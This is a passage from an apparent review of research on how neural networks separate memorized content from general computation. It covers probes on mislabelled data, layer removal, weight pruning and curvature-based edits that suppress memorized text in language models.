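A network that memorizes many wrong labels usually does badly on new images. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether such a network has lost the ability to generalize or only fails to use it. For each label, they took one layer's activations for all the training images with that label, including mislabeled ones, and found the main directions in which these activations vary. They assigned each new image to the class whose directions best fitted its activations. This simple classifier, called a probe, used only information that the network had in training.

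For handwritten digits with 80% of the labels randomized, the network classified 34% of new images correctly and the probe more than 80%. For pictures of clothing, the network classified 25% correctly and the probe about 75%. The probe was more accurate than the network in every partly randomized case except one, a larger network with 20% of its labels randomized.

Part of this success comes from the images, not from what the network has learned. In a second paper, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026), Ketha and Ramaswamy report that the probe scores well above chance even on untrained networks. Images of the same digit look alike, and layers with random weights preserve some of this likeness. In the earlier study, they had also trained a network on digits whose labels were all random. A probe built with the true labels classified 95% of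 new images correctly, although the network could not have learned anything about digits from its training labels.

Changing the network gives better evidence than a probe because it shows whether the network can use the information. The second paper replaces the last layer's weights with ones calculated from the activations and the training labels. In many cases, this improved accuracy on new images without further training. Like Liu and Lu's filter, the replacement recovered an ability that the memorized answers had hidden.

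### A model with an exact solution

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study a task simple enough to analyse mathematically. Each training input x is a list of d random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule,

y = sign(w⋆ · x / √d)

where w⋆ is a hidden list of weights. With probability ε, the label is +1 or −1 at random, and this represents a fact. The learner cannot tell which labels are facts. Facts are therefore identical to label noise in training, but the scoring is different, because the learner has to recall the facts as well as apply the rule to new inputs.

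A linear model cannot do both well. If it learned w⋆ exactly, it would get half the facts wrong. More flexible models base their answer on how similar an input is to each training input. For the family of models that Farné and colleagues analyse, the results are the same as with this measure of similarity:

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

Here ρ is the overlap between two inputs, which is 1 if they are identical and about 1/√d if they are unrelated, and μ₁ and μ⋆ depend on the model. If d is 10,000, ρ is about 0.01 for unrelated inputs and ρ² is about 0.0001. The ρ term lets every training example contribute a little to each new answer, and these contributions add up to the rule. The ρ² term is almost zero unless the input repeats a training input, so it can store a fact with little effect on other answers.

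Whether a model can both recall the facts and generalize depends on the balance between μ₁ and μ⋆. In one case, 10% of the labels were facts and the lowest possible error on new inputs was 20.1%. A model equivalent to an extremely wide layer of ReLU units could reach 20.3%. With some settings it could recall almost all the facts and still generalize well, which a model with a different activation function could not do.

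Farné and colleagues' model suggests why deleting units often separates memory from rules imperfectly, although they did not ablate anything. In the equivalent network, each unit contributes to both terms because its activation function has straight-line and curved parts. Deleting units would weaken both terms, while replacing the activation function with a straight line would remove only the term that stores facts. Liu and Lu made a similar change to their arithmetic networks, replacing ReLU with squaring after training. The networks then recalled fewer wrong answers and did as well or better on new sums.

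### How wrong labels differ from ordinary memories

The experiments with wrong labels rule out frequency as the explanation for the gap between facts and procedures in language models, because the wrong examples are easier to remove even though they appear in training as often as the correct ones. The results fit both the capacity argument and the connectionist view, since wrong labels take up more storage and also lack support from similar examples.

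Unlike most facts, wrong labels also conflict with the rule. Maini and colleagues found that in every layer, the weight changes that would help with wrong labels were nearly opposite to those that would help with correct ones. A network learning that Paris is the capital of France does not have to overcome a rule that gives another answer. Wrong labels are therefore a better model of irregular verbs than of capital cities, and they probably exaggerate how easily damage destroys ordinary facts.

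Some findings extend beyond wrong labels. Maini and colleagues repeated their layer experiments on rare but correctly labelled images and again found no single layer that held the memorized answers, though they did not repeat the neuron counts. Merullo and colleagues, who work mainly on language models, also tested their method on an image network trained with wrong labels.

Memorized text differs most from these artificial cases. A network can't predict a random label from general patterns, but grammar and topic make many words in a passage easy to guess. General computation therefore helps produce the passage instead of working against it, and damaging that computation could stop the network from reciting the passage even if the memorized information were still there.

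## Whether the order of loss depends on what is cut

Most of the results on language models so far come from weight pruning, which removes weights from every layer but keeps all the layers. Layer removal deletes everything at one depth and leaves the other layers intact. The two methods seem to destroy abilities in different orders, which would be unexpected if some abilities were simply more robust than others. Weight pruning tends to destroy factual recall before the ability to use a passage or examples in the prompt, and in one large reasoning model recall also began to decline before mathematics. When researchers remove layers, mathematics usually fails first.

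### Removing one layer at a time

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the attention and MLP weights in one layer to zero, tested the model, and repeated this for every layer of Qwen-2.5-7B (28 layers) and Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers). The tests were 1,000 school word problems from GSM8K, 500 harder problems from MATH500, and 1,000 TriviaQA questions without a supporting passage.

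The models could not produce coherent text without certain early layers. Among the remaining layers, a few were critical for mathematics. Removing layer 23 from Qwen, or layer 15 or 18 from Llama, reduced math accuracy by 60 to 80%. On TriviaQA, the largest drops were between 10 and 30%, and no layer stood out. This suggests that Qwen's layer 23 matters for mathematics in particular, since general damage should have sharply lowered its TriviaQA scores too.

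The same layers were critical in four versions of each model: the original, one trained to follow instructions, one trained to imitate a reasoning model, and one trained by reinforcement learning. They were also critical at all five difficulty levels of MATH500.

The damaged models' answers suggest that they could still plan a solution but had trouble with the arithmetic. One problem asks how many hours a reader needs for 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. Without layer 23, Qwen correctly worked out a speed of 0.4 pages per minute and decided to divide 120 by 0.4, but gave the result as 2,400 instead of 300. Without layer 15, Llama also planned the solution sensibly, but calculated 20/8 as 4 and 480/60 as 96.

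Removing only the MLP block from Llama's layer 18 did about as much harm as removing the whole layer. MLP blocks therefore do more than store facts, although pruning them hurt factual recall most in Jin and colleagues' study.

### Reading from the prompt survives

Jin and colleagues compared recall with reading and learning from the prompt, not with mathematics. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed single layers from Llama-3.1-8B and tested abilities closer to these. In one task, the model looked up the value paired with a given key. Removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 percentage points, but removing any later layer left it nearly perfect. In another task, the model answered science questions with or without supporting evidence. For almost every layer removed, its score was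 higher and fell less with the evidence than without it.

This is the order that Jin and colleagues found by pruning weights. Removing layers therefore makes mathematics and some related skills more fragile than recall, but not every procedure. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* reports that removing a single layer can also ruin a model's ability to write code, while its article summaries mostly stay as good as before.

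### Removing several layers, then retraining

Dhoka and colleagues removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four small models and tested six abilities. Function calling means invoking a software tool with the right arguments, and structured output means producing data in a required format. The safety test rewards a model for refusing dangerous requests and answering harmless ones. The knowledge test, MMLU, is multiple choice. These are the chance-corrected retention scores:

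| Ability | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | SmolLM2-1.7B | OLMo-2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers removed | 2 of 16 | 7 of 28 | 4 of 24 | 2 of 16 |
| Function calling | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Structured output | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | −0.05 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.09 |
| Safety | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| Instruction following | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.66 |

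Function calling and mathematics collapsed in every model. Before the correction, knowledge seemed to survive in every model, with retention between 0.57 and 0.87. In the corrected results, only SmolLM2 kept most of its knowledge, and the order of failure varied more between models. The study is therefore good evidence that mathematics fails early, but not that knowledge outlasts it.

Removing less of the network doesn't settle this. With one layer removed, Llama kept at least 0.75 of its raw score on everything except mathematics, where it kept 0.35. But its original knowledge score was 32%, and 0.75 of that is 24%, which is no better than guessing among four options.

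Dhoka and colleagues then retrained the damaged models on a million tokens of mixed training data. Function calling recovered to between 0.88 and 0.97 of its original score in three models and to 0.54 in Qwen. Mathematics recovered to only between 0.15 and 0.38, and four and a half times as much training raised this to between 0.29 and 0.58. The mathematics data came from GSM8K's training set, so recovery on unfamiliar kinds of problems may be lower.

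Function calling probably recovered quickly because much of the original failure was in formatting. The damaged Llama model produced a tool call that software could read for only 6% of the prompts, and the damaged Qwen model for none. A model can fail this way and still be able to choose the right tool. Mathematics had the same initial score, but the underlying ability was more badly damaged.

Larger models recover unevenly too. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning* removed a quarter of the layers from Llama-3.1-8B, which lowered its GSM8K score from 79.3% to 0.9%. Retraining all the remaining weights on the intact model's solutions to GSM8K's training problems raised the score to at most 51.5%. With a more general retraining method, the same model regained about 90% of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63% on tasks that required a written answer.

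### Removing neurons from every layer

Width pruning keeps every layer but narrows it by deleting whole neurons or attention heads. In *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following*, Martra (2025) pruned MLP neurons in Llama-3.2 models, where each neuron has two sets of incoming weights. Martra subtracted the smallest weight in each set from the largest, added the two differences, and deleted the neurons with the lowest totals.

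Knowledge and mathematics declined together. In the 3-billion-parameter model, deleting 10% of the MLP neurons lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.1% to 43.3% and GSM8K accuracy from 26.8% to 14.2%. After correction for chance, the model kept 59% of its MMLU score and 53% of its GSM8K score. After 20% of the neurons were deleted, it kept 13% of its MMLU score and 27% of its GSM8K score. The order of loss therefore reversed between the 10% and 20% deletions.

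The third ability, the one Martra's title refers to, is following instructions. Scores on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys instructions about the form of its answer, rose from 9.4% to 13.1% once 10% of the neurons had been deleted, and later reached 16.5%. But the model barely followed instructions to begin with, so there was little ability to preserve. In the only version tested that had been trained to follow instructions, a 1-billion-parameter model, deleting 40% of the neurons lowered the score from 36.4% to 14.6%. The results also depended heavily on which neurons were deleted, as three other ways of ranking them wrecked the 1-billion-parameter model at 10%.

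Huang, Thede and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models*, compared removing layers with removing neurons and heads in the same three models, which answer questions about images. They cut only the language part of each model. Removing layers harmed complex reasoning disproportionately by comparison. Since the models and tests were the same, differences between studies can't explain this result. The comparison doesn't show what happens to recall of facts without an image.

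### Multiple choice and long answers

Some of the apparent order comes from how researchers score the answers. On multiple-choice tests, they often compare the probabilities a model gives to the listed options instead of having it write an answer. Song and colleagues scored the same MMLU questions both ways. When they compared probabilities, only the loss of the earliest layers did much harm. When the model had to generate its answer, removing middle and deep layers also lowered performance.

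This weakens their conclusion that knowledge depends on shallow layers and reasoning on deeper ones, because they scored most of their knowledge tests by probabilities but GSM8K by generated solutions. On MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, removing a layer from Llama-3.1-8B lowered accuracy by at most about 6 percentage points. On GSM8K, the most damaging removals lowered it by 60 or more. The tests contain different problems, and guessing earns points only on MathQA, but the gap is still large enough to take seriously.

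Damage can even raise a probability-based score. In Martra's smaller model, heavy pruning increased one score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 37.7% to 46.6%. That score depends on how the model divides its probability among true and false answers. The model ranked the single correct answer first on 23.8% of questions, barely up from 23.4% before pruning. Martra concludes that pruning had probably just made the model less confident.

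Scoring doesn't explain the gap that Nepal and colleagues found, because their models had to write answers to TriviaQA too. The length of the answers might explain it. A trivia answer is a few words, while a solution to a word problem can take many steps, and one mistake makes the answer wrong. If damage leaves each step with a 95% chance of being right, a ten-step solution succeeds about 60% of the time and a twenty-step solution about 36%.

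To test this, *On the Limits of Layer Pruning* used sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, whose answer is a single digit, and checked whether the model gave the right digit the highest probability. The model wrote no solution, so errors could not build up over several tokens. Removing a quarter of Qwen-2.5-7B's layers still lowered accuracy from 96% to 37%, and retraining raised it only to 74%. When the model wrote its answer freely, accuracy was lower at every stage. Length therefore makes the loss worse, but removing layers also damages the calculation itself. In a similar test with computer code, the model had only to supply one missing closing bracket. Layer removal roughly halved accuracy, and retraining restored only 9.5 points.

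The researchers also had another AI model classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen model and 100 from the pruned and retrained one. Logical errors made up 67 of the first group and 66 of the second, while pure calculation errors rose from 14 to 23. But the intact model failed only about 11% of the problems, and the retrained one failed about 70%. On these figures, logical errors rose from roughly 7% of all problems to 47%, and pure calculation errors from 1.5% to 16%. Both logic and calculation therefore got much worse, and calculation worsened more in proportion.

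Removing layers damages even a one-digit sum, but pruning 60% of the weights seems to leave most single steps working while the long sequence breaks down. At this sparsity, the 7-billion-parameter model that often failed to stop in Nguyen and colleagues' study still solved 93.5% of the problems it finished, counting only those the intact model could solve. Given the intact model's reasoning up to the point where the intact model had stopped, the pruned model assigned stopping a probability above 90%. But when it wrote its own reasoning, it fell into loops. After a paragraph that repeated earlier text, the next one also did so 33% of the time, compared with 3% in the intact model.

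### The text used to choose the weights

The sample text used to guide weight pruning is another possible cause. Lucas, Behdin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Accurately Pruned via Chain-of-Thought Reconstruction*, argue that ordinary samples work poorly for pruning reasoning models, because these models spend most of their time processing text they have just written, and web pages or problem statements don't include such text.

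They pruned models with three kinds of sample: web text, mathematics problems without solutions, and the same problems followed by the model's own reasoning. These are the accuracies at 50% sparsity:

| Model and test | Intact | Web text | Problems only | Problems and own reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH500 | 93.6% | 74.4% | 81.2% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, MATH500 | 95.4% | 81.8% | 89.2% | 90.4% |
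| Qwen3-8B, AIME 2025 | 63.3% | 3.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

Qwen3-8B keeps most of its competition mathematics or almost none, depending on the sample. Zhang and colleagues used ordinary web text, according to Lucas and colleagues, so some of the mathematical decline in their pruning curves came from the sample rather than the number of weights removed. With a better sample, the 70-billion-parameter model would probably have kept its mathematics longer and lost its facts first by a wider margin.

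Lucas and colleagues tested only mathematics and code. SparseGPT has to delete half the weights in each layer whatever the sample, so a method that protects the weights used in reasoning must delete others instead. Some of those may hold facts that never come up in mathematics problems. These experiments don't show how much of the improvement in reasoning came from deleting weights needed for recall.

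This explanation works for weight pruning but not for layer removal. Nepal and colleagues removed every layer in turn, so no sample biased the choice. Dhoka and colleagues chose layers using a sample of answers written by the intact models. The sample included solutions to mathematics problems, yet mathematical performance still collapsed. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning* repeatedly removed whichever layer of one Qwen model did the least harm to its GSM8K score. After seven layers, that score had still fallen from 89.4% to 2.1%.

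### Successive steps

The remaining explanation is that calculation needs layers to work in sequence, since a layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. To answer (7 + 5) − 6 in its first token, a model may have to compute 12 in one layer before a later layer can subtract 6. Removing a layer in between would interrupt this sequence. By contrast, several layers may each add part of a fact to the residual stream, so losing one would be less serious.

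The number of layers left can't fully explain the loss of mathematical ability. If it did, removing any middle layer would ruin mathematics, but some early layers of Qwen and some deep layers of Llama are almost dispensable, even for word problems. Written reasoning also gives a model more steps than it has layers, because the whole network runs again for every token.

A narrower version fits better, in which calculation needs a few layers whose work no other layer can take over. This resembles Chater's teacher and fruit picker, who differed in whether they had a substitute for an injured limb. Nepal and colleagues also found that how tokens group together inside the network changes most around the critical layers during mathematics and hardly changes during trivia questions. They present this as exploratory because they used only one long prompt per task.

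### How the studies compare

| Study | Cut | Tasks compared | What failed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Scattered weights | Recall, reading a passage, learning from examples | Recall |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scattered weights | Recall, mathematics, logic | Recall at 40% sparsity in the Llama model, but mathematics in the Qwen model |
| Nepal and colleagues | One layer | Recall, mathematics | Mathematics |
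| Song and colleagues | One layer | Knowledge, lookup, mathematics | Mathematics, when the model had to write the solution |
| *On the Limits of Layer Pruning* | A quarter of the layers | Multiple choice, mathematics, code | Mathematics and code |
| Dhoka and colleagues | An eighth to a quarter of the layers | Six abilities | Function calling and mathematics, though knowledge fell as far in one model |
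| Martra | MLP neurons in every layer | Knowledge, mathematics, instruction following | Knowledge and mathematics together |
| Huang and colleagues | Layers, or neurons and heads | Questions about images | Complex reasoning suffered more from losing layers |

The capacity argument predicts these results poorly. One layer of Qwen-2.5-7B holds about a twenty-eighth of the weights in its layers, so by this argument removing it should destroy roughly 4% of the stored facts and little else. Recall fell by more than that in the worst cases, presumably because the layer also helps retrieve facts stored elsewhere, and mathematics performance fell far more. The size of a cut is also a poor predictor of the damage. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model can lose half its weights and still solve 90% of the MATH500 problems, while another with a quarter of its layers removed solves almost no GSM8K problems.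 The capacity argument roughly predicts the order of failure, but only when the damage is spread thinly.

On the connectionist view, mathematics fails early under layer removal because its support is concentrated in a few layers, while support for facts is spread across many. This is plausible, but so far the main evidence that support for mathematics is concentrated is the same early failure the view is meant to explain. The view is better supported within one kind of content, because Wang and Bagci's frequency effect also held under layer removal.

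The reversal is useful but incomplete evidence that damage reveals separate mechanisms. Nepal and colleagues found a single dissociation, since no layer was critical for recall but dispensable for mathematics. Weight pruning seems to show the opposite pattern, but mostly in other models and on other tests, so the scores do not cross in the way Shallice required. Even if they did, the type of damage might be the cause, as it was in Bullinaria's networks, which had no separate parts for rules and exceptions. A better experiment would prune weights from one copy of a model, remove layers from another, and give both the same open trivia questions and one-digit sums at several levels of damage.

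## Removing weight directions by loss curvature

Weight pruning, neuron deletion and layer removal all remove parts that a network's designers defined, but memorized content may not be divided up the same way. In Liu and Lu's arithmetic networks, filtering frequencies out of every neuron recovered the rule better than selecting whole neurons did. In October 2025, Merullo and colleagues at the AI interpretability company Goodfire tried something comparable on language models. They removed directions in weight space, which are patterns of change across many weights at once. They chose these directions by loss curvature, which measures how sharply the error rises as the weights move in a given direction.

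### Sharp for one example, flat on average

An earlier paper, *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2024), proposed measuring how much a network has memorized a training example by how sharply the loss curves around it. If a network has stored one exact item, a small disturbance can break the match and sharply increase the error on that item. General patterns usually tolerate small disturbances better.

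Merullo and colleagues average the curvature over many examples, which reverses the ranking. Suppose a memorized passage is one of 1,000 training examples, and one direction in the weights matters only for that passage. The loss curvature along this direction is 100 for the passage and 0 for the other 999 examples, so the average is 0.1. A second direction serves a mechanism that all the examples share and has a curvature of 1 for each, so its average is 1. The first direction is a hundred times sharper than the second for the passage alone, but ten times flatter on average.

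Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove what only a few examples depend on. But average curvature reflects how many examples depend on a direction and how strongly, not whether the content is memorized. If ten of the 1,000 examples are copies of the passage, its average rises to 1, the same as the shared mechanism's. And if only one example in 1,000 depends on some general procedure, with a curvature of 100, that procedure averages 0.1, the same as a passage that appears once.

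The link between an individual item's curvature and its memorization is also weaker in image generators. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained models that create images by removing noise step by step. Like Garg and colleagues, they measured the curvature of the loss with respect to the image rather than the weights. Average curvature over the training images rose as the models began to copy them, but once copying was heavy, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model reproduced it.

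### From activations and gradients to an edited matrix

Nobody can calculate the full curvature of a large model, because even a single weight matrix with 4,000 inputs and 11,000 outputs has 44 million weights and about 2 × 10¹⁵ second derivatives. Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature), which approximates the curvature using only two much smaller tables for each weight matrix.

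Let a be the activations that enter a weight matrix W for one token, and let g be the gradient at its output, meaning the slope of the loss along each output. Take a direction uvᵀ, where u is a pattern over the outputs and v a pattern over the inputs. If W moves a small distance along it, the loss for that token changes in proportion to (uᵀg)(vᵀa). The average square of this change estimates the curvature. K-FAC treats activations and gradients as independent, so the average of the product becomes a product of averages:

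average of (uᵀg)²(vᵀa)² ≈ (uᵀGu)(vᵀAv)

Here A is the average of aaᵀ and G the average of ggᵀ. These are covariance matrices: A records which activations tend to be large together, and G does the same for gradients. The edit then takes five steps:

1. Run about 20 million tokens of training text through the model and calculate A and G for each matrix. The loss uses answers drawn from the model's own predictions, so this step needs no labels.
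2. Find the eigenvectors of A and G. These are perpendicular directions, and each has an eigenvalue that gives the average squared size of the activations or gradients along it. The columns of U_G and U_A hold the eigenvectors, and λᵢ and μⱼ are the eigenvalues of G and A.
3. Rewrite the weights in these directions as C = U_Gᵀ W U_A. Each coefficient Cᵢⱼ says how much of W lies along the pair formed by gradient direction i and activation direction j.
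4. Score each pair by its estimated curvature, λᵢμⱼ.
5. Keep the highest-scoring pairs until they hold a chosen share of the total score, set the other coefficients to zero, and convert back:

W′ = U_G (C ⊙ M) U_Aᵀ

M contains a 1 for every pair to keep and a 0 for every other pair, and ⊙ multiplies the two tables entry by entry.

Suppose the gradient eigenvalues are 4 and 1 and the activation eigenvalues are 3 and 0.5. The four pairs score 12, 2, 3 and 0.5, for a total of 17.5. A threshold of 60% keeps only the first pair, which holds 69% of the total. A threshold of 80% keeps the pairs that score 12 and 3. Unlike the score in Optimal Brain Damage, this one ignores the size of the coefficient, so the edit can delete a large part of the matrix if the loss is flat enough in that direction.

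Merullo and colleagues applied the edit to OLMo-2 7B, a language model with public training data. They edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25 of 32, with a threshold of 60%, and left the attention blocks unchanged. They chose these settings by testing combinations of up to three layers and thresholds from 60 to 90% on text they knew the model had memorized. This tuning required examples of memorized text, although the edit itself does not. They used 500 memorized passages for tuning and another 500 for testing.

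### What the edited model lost

The edit reduced the share of test passages that OLMo-2 7B continued exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. On a set of famous historical quotations that were not used in tuning, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. After BalancedSubnet, an unlearning method trained on examples of memorized text, the model still recited 60% of the quotations. When near matches are included, the edited model still recited 8.8% of the passages and 23.8% of the quotations. Shifting the position of the prompts also brought some text back, increasing the average exact match from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

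The model also became worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, so the geometric mean probability it gave to the correct next word fell by about a sixth.

The edited model could still recite some very common texts, at least in part. It continued the preamble to the US Constitution correctly. Given the start of the first Harry Potter novel, it mentioned Privet Drive but put it in London. The averaging argument predicts this for text that appears many times in the training data, though a few examples are only an illustration.

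Across the other tests, raw retention was 95–106% on logic, 93–99% on questions with a supporting passage, 74–86% on questions without one, and 66–74% on arithmetic, compared with 3–16% on memorized text. Some individual scores show how sharp the contrasts were:

| Test | Intact | Edited | Raw retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |
| Logical deduction, five objects | 40.4% | 40.4% | 100% |
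| TriviaQA, open-book | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| TriviaQA, closed-book | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| GSM8K word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Object counting | 62.4% | 39.6% | 63% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |

The intact model scored almost the same on TriviaQA with and without the passage, so a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain why removing weight directions lowered its score more without the passage. This comparison is cleaner than the one in Jin and colleagues' pruning study, and both support the same conclusion.

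Three of the logic tests ask a model to track objects as people swap them. The intact model scored 34.8, 20.4 and 15.2% on these, close to the 33.3, 20.0 and 14.3% expected from guessing among three, five and seven options, so it had almost no ability to lose. The two logic tests in the table are more informative because the intact model scored well above chance on both. On Boolean expressions, the edited model retained 118% of the intact model's accuracy above chance. The model wrote out its reasoning on that test, so the need for a long answer can't explain the losses in arithmetic.

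One GSM8K problem shows the damage. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model correctly calculated 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, using the same wording as the intact model. It set up the sum 20 + 80 + 160 but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Nepal and colleagues saw similar errors after removing a whole layer.

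Merullo and colleagues also give, as an example of improved reasoning, a Boolean problem that only the edited model got right. It is a poor example because the edited model corrected one of the intact model's mistakes but repeated another, evaluating "False or not True" as true. The second mistake happened not to affect the answer.

Accuracy fell most on rare facts. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the intact model. The ranking by frequency is approximate because it comes from an indirect measure in an earlier OLMo model. Still, the pattern matches what Wang and Bagci found under seven other kinds of damage.

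The activations may explain why performance fell more on some tests than on others. In the layers that Merullo and colleagues edited, memorized text activated the flat directions about 1.6 times as strongly as science questions with a supporting fact did, and simple sums activated them more than ordinary text did. But at the input to layer 22, memorized text activated even the flattest half of the directions only 23% more strongly than other text did, so most of their activation was not specific to memorization.

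### Wrong labels, and a simpler cut

The same edit worked on a vision transformer, which applies the transformer design to patches of an image. Merullo and colleagues trained one with 86 million parameters on ImageNet after giving 10% of the images random labels. They then edited the MLP blocks in the first and last of its 12 layers, with a threshold of 75%. The network gave the memorized label to 81.6% of the mislabelled images before the edit and 3.5% after it, and the true label to 10.5% before and 66.5% after. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The same network trained without wrong labels reached 77.2%, so the edit recovered nearly half of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels.

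These gains are stronger evidence that the edit separates memory from general computation than the language results are, because the network improved at the general task. The arithmetic networks showed the same pattern, with memorized answers hiding a rule the network had already learned.

It is less clear that these results depend on curvature. Merullo and colleagues also tried singular value decomposition (SVD), which needs no data and ranks the directions in a matrix by how strongly the matrix amplifies inputs along them. Removing the weakest directions reduced recitation in the 7-billion-parameter model to 3.0% of passages and 17.5% of quotations, with a perplexity of 22.5. All three results are about as good as the curvature edit's. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the strongest directions may line up with the most common activations, but they did not test this directly.

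Curvature did better than SVD in two other comparisons. In a model with 1 billion parameters, it left 27.7% of the quotations intact, compared with 39.6% for SVD. In the vision transformer, SVD suppressed the memorized labels as well as curvature did but raised accuracy on new images less, to 67.8%.

### Tests with exact curvature

K-FAC's assumption that activations and gradients are independent is doubtful for memorized text, where one particular activation may occur with one particular gradient. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, avoided the assumption by calculating each layer's curvature exactly, which is possible only in small networks. They trained a 20-layer image classifier on photographs in ten classes, plus 500 images of random noise with random labels. When they kept only the 45 or so sharpest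 directions in the first layer, the network classified photographs almost as well as before but gave fewer than 30% of the noise images their memorized labels. In the last layer, no setting separated the two kinds of image.

A second network was trained on photographs, 10% of which had wrong labels. When Bernstein and colleagues calculated the curvature using only correctly labelled images, they could separate the true task from the wrong labels. With mislabelled images in the sample, the separation was weaker in one late layer and failed when they edited all the layers together. An experimenter may therefore need to know in advance which examples are correctly labelled. This matters less for language models if memorized passages make up only a small part of the sample text.

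Bernstein and colleagues also measured how much each image contributed to the curvature along each direction. Noise images contributed mostly to the flat directions, as the averaging argument predicts. Mislabelled photographs contributed in the same proportion to sharp and flat directions, presumably because a mislabelled photograph of a dog still looks like a dog and activates the same shared features. A memorized passage probably resembles the mislabelled photographs more than the noise, since most of its grammar and vocabulary is ordinary.

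To test the other half of the argument, they removed the sharpest directions of one image at a time. Noise images lost their labels more easily than photographs did, and mislabelled photographs reverted to their true label more often than they kept the false one. Removing nine directions for a photograph hardly affected the other photographs, but removing nine for a noise image lowered accuracy on the whole set of noise images to 75.6%, so those directions were not entirely specific to that image.

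In another experiment, on in-context learning, a three-layer transformer had to infer a linear formula from examples in its prompt. When it trained on only a few formulas, it first learned to handle new ones, then lost much of this ability as it memorized the training formulas. Removing flat directions from the second layer's MLP block recovered about half of the lost performance on new formulas and reduced performance on the memorized ones. The same edit to that layer's attention block only reduced performance.

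A simplified model explains what such an edit can destroy by accident. Each input has r informative features and d "barcode" features, which are random numbers that help identify an example but say nothing about its label. A linear network trained on n examples with some wrong labels will use the barcodes to fit the errors. Deleting the barcode weights after training lowers the error on new examples by

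(variance of the label noise) × d / (n − r − d − 1)

With 1,000 examples, 10 informative features and 400 barcodes, the improvement is 0.68 times the variance of the noise. In a real network, nobody can see which features are barcodes, so the edit has to rank directions by their variance in the data, which plays the role of curvature here. Barcode features have a variance of 1. An informative feature blends in with them unless its variance exceeds

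1 + √(d / (n − r))

which is 1.64 in this case. The edit would therefore damage a useful feature with a variance of 1.5, even though that feature varies more than any barcode. Rare facts may be lost in the same way.

A model can also store new facts in flat directions with little harm to its other abilities. *CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) used K-FAC to restrict weight changes to these directions when writing new facts into a model. Average performance on other tests, including GSM8K, fell by less than 1%, whereas Merullo and colleagues' edit lowered OLMo-2's GSM8K score by a third. One likely reason is that curvature estimates the effect of small weight changes. Writing a fact can take only a small change along a flat direction, but deleting everything stored there is a large change, and the estimate may no longer hold.

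It is also unclear which layers to edit. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, traced the loss on memorized sequences through the training of the Pythia models and found that the lower layers were the most involved. Merullo and colleagues edited layers in the last third of OLMo-2. Both results may be right, since the models and methods differ. But Merullo and colleagues' ranking of abilities comes from editing one set of layers and removing one amount of weight directions. Nepal and colleagues found that a single layer can be critical for mathematics, so editing other layers might change where arithmetic ranks.

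### Is arithmetic memorized?

Merullo and colleagues leave open why arithmetic performance fell so much. The model may have memorized individual sums, may rely on many narrow rules of thumb, or may use a precise algorithm that occupies directions the model does not need for most text. Goodfire's own account of the research, *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, compares the model to people who rely on multiplication tables for mental arithmetic.

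A model with 7 billion parameters has enough room to memorize the sum of every pair of numbers below 100. There are 10,000 such pairs, and each sum takes less than eight bits to specify. At Morris and colleagues' rate of 3.6 bits per parameter, about 21,000 of the 7 billion parameters could hold them all.

Studies of how models calculate suggest that they don't simply look up answers. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) tested Llama3-8B and three other models on problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of each layer's neurons, were enough to produce most of the correct answers. The researchers matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns. One, for example, was active when the answer to a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and it made all the answers in that range more likely. Many such neurons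 together single out the right number.

When Nikankin and colleagues disabled all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on problems that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than on problems that did not fit. They conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorized sums. Such heuristics would be vulnerable to the curvature edit because each applies to only some calculations, and calculations are only a small part of the text.

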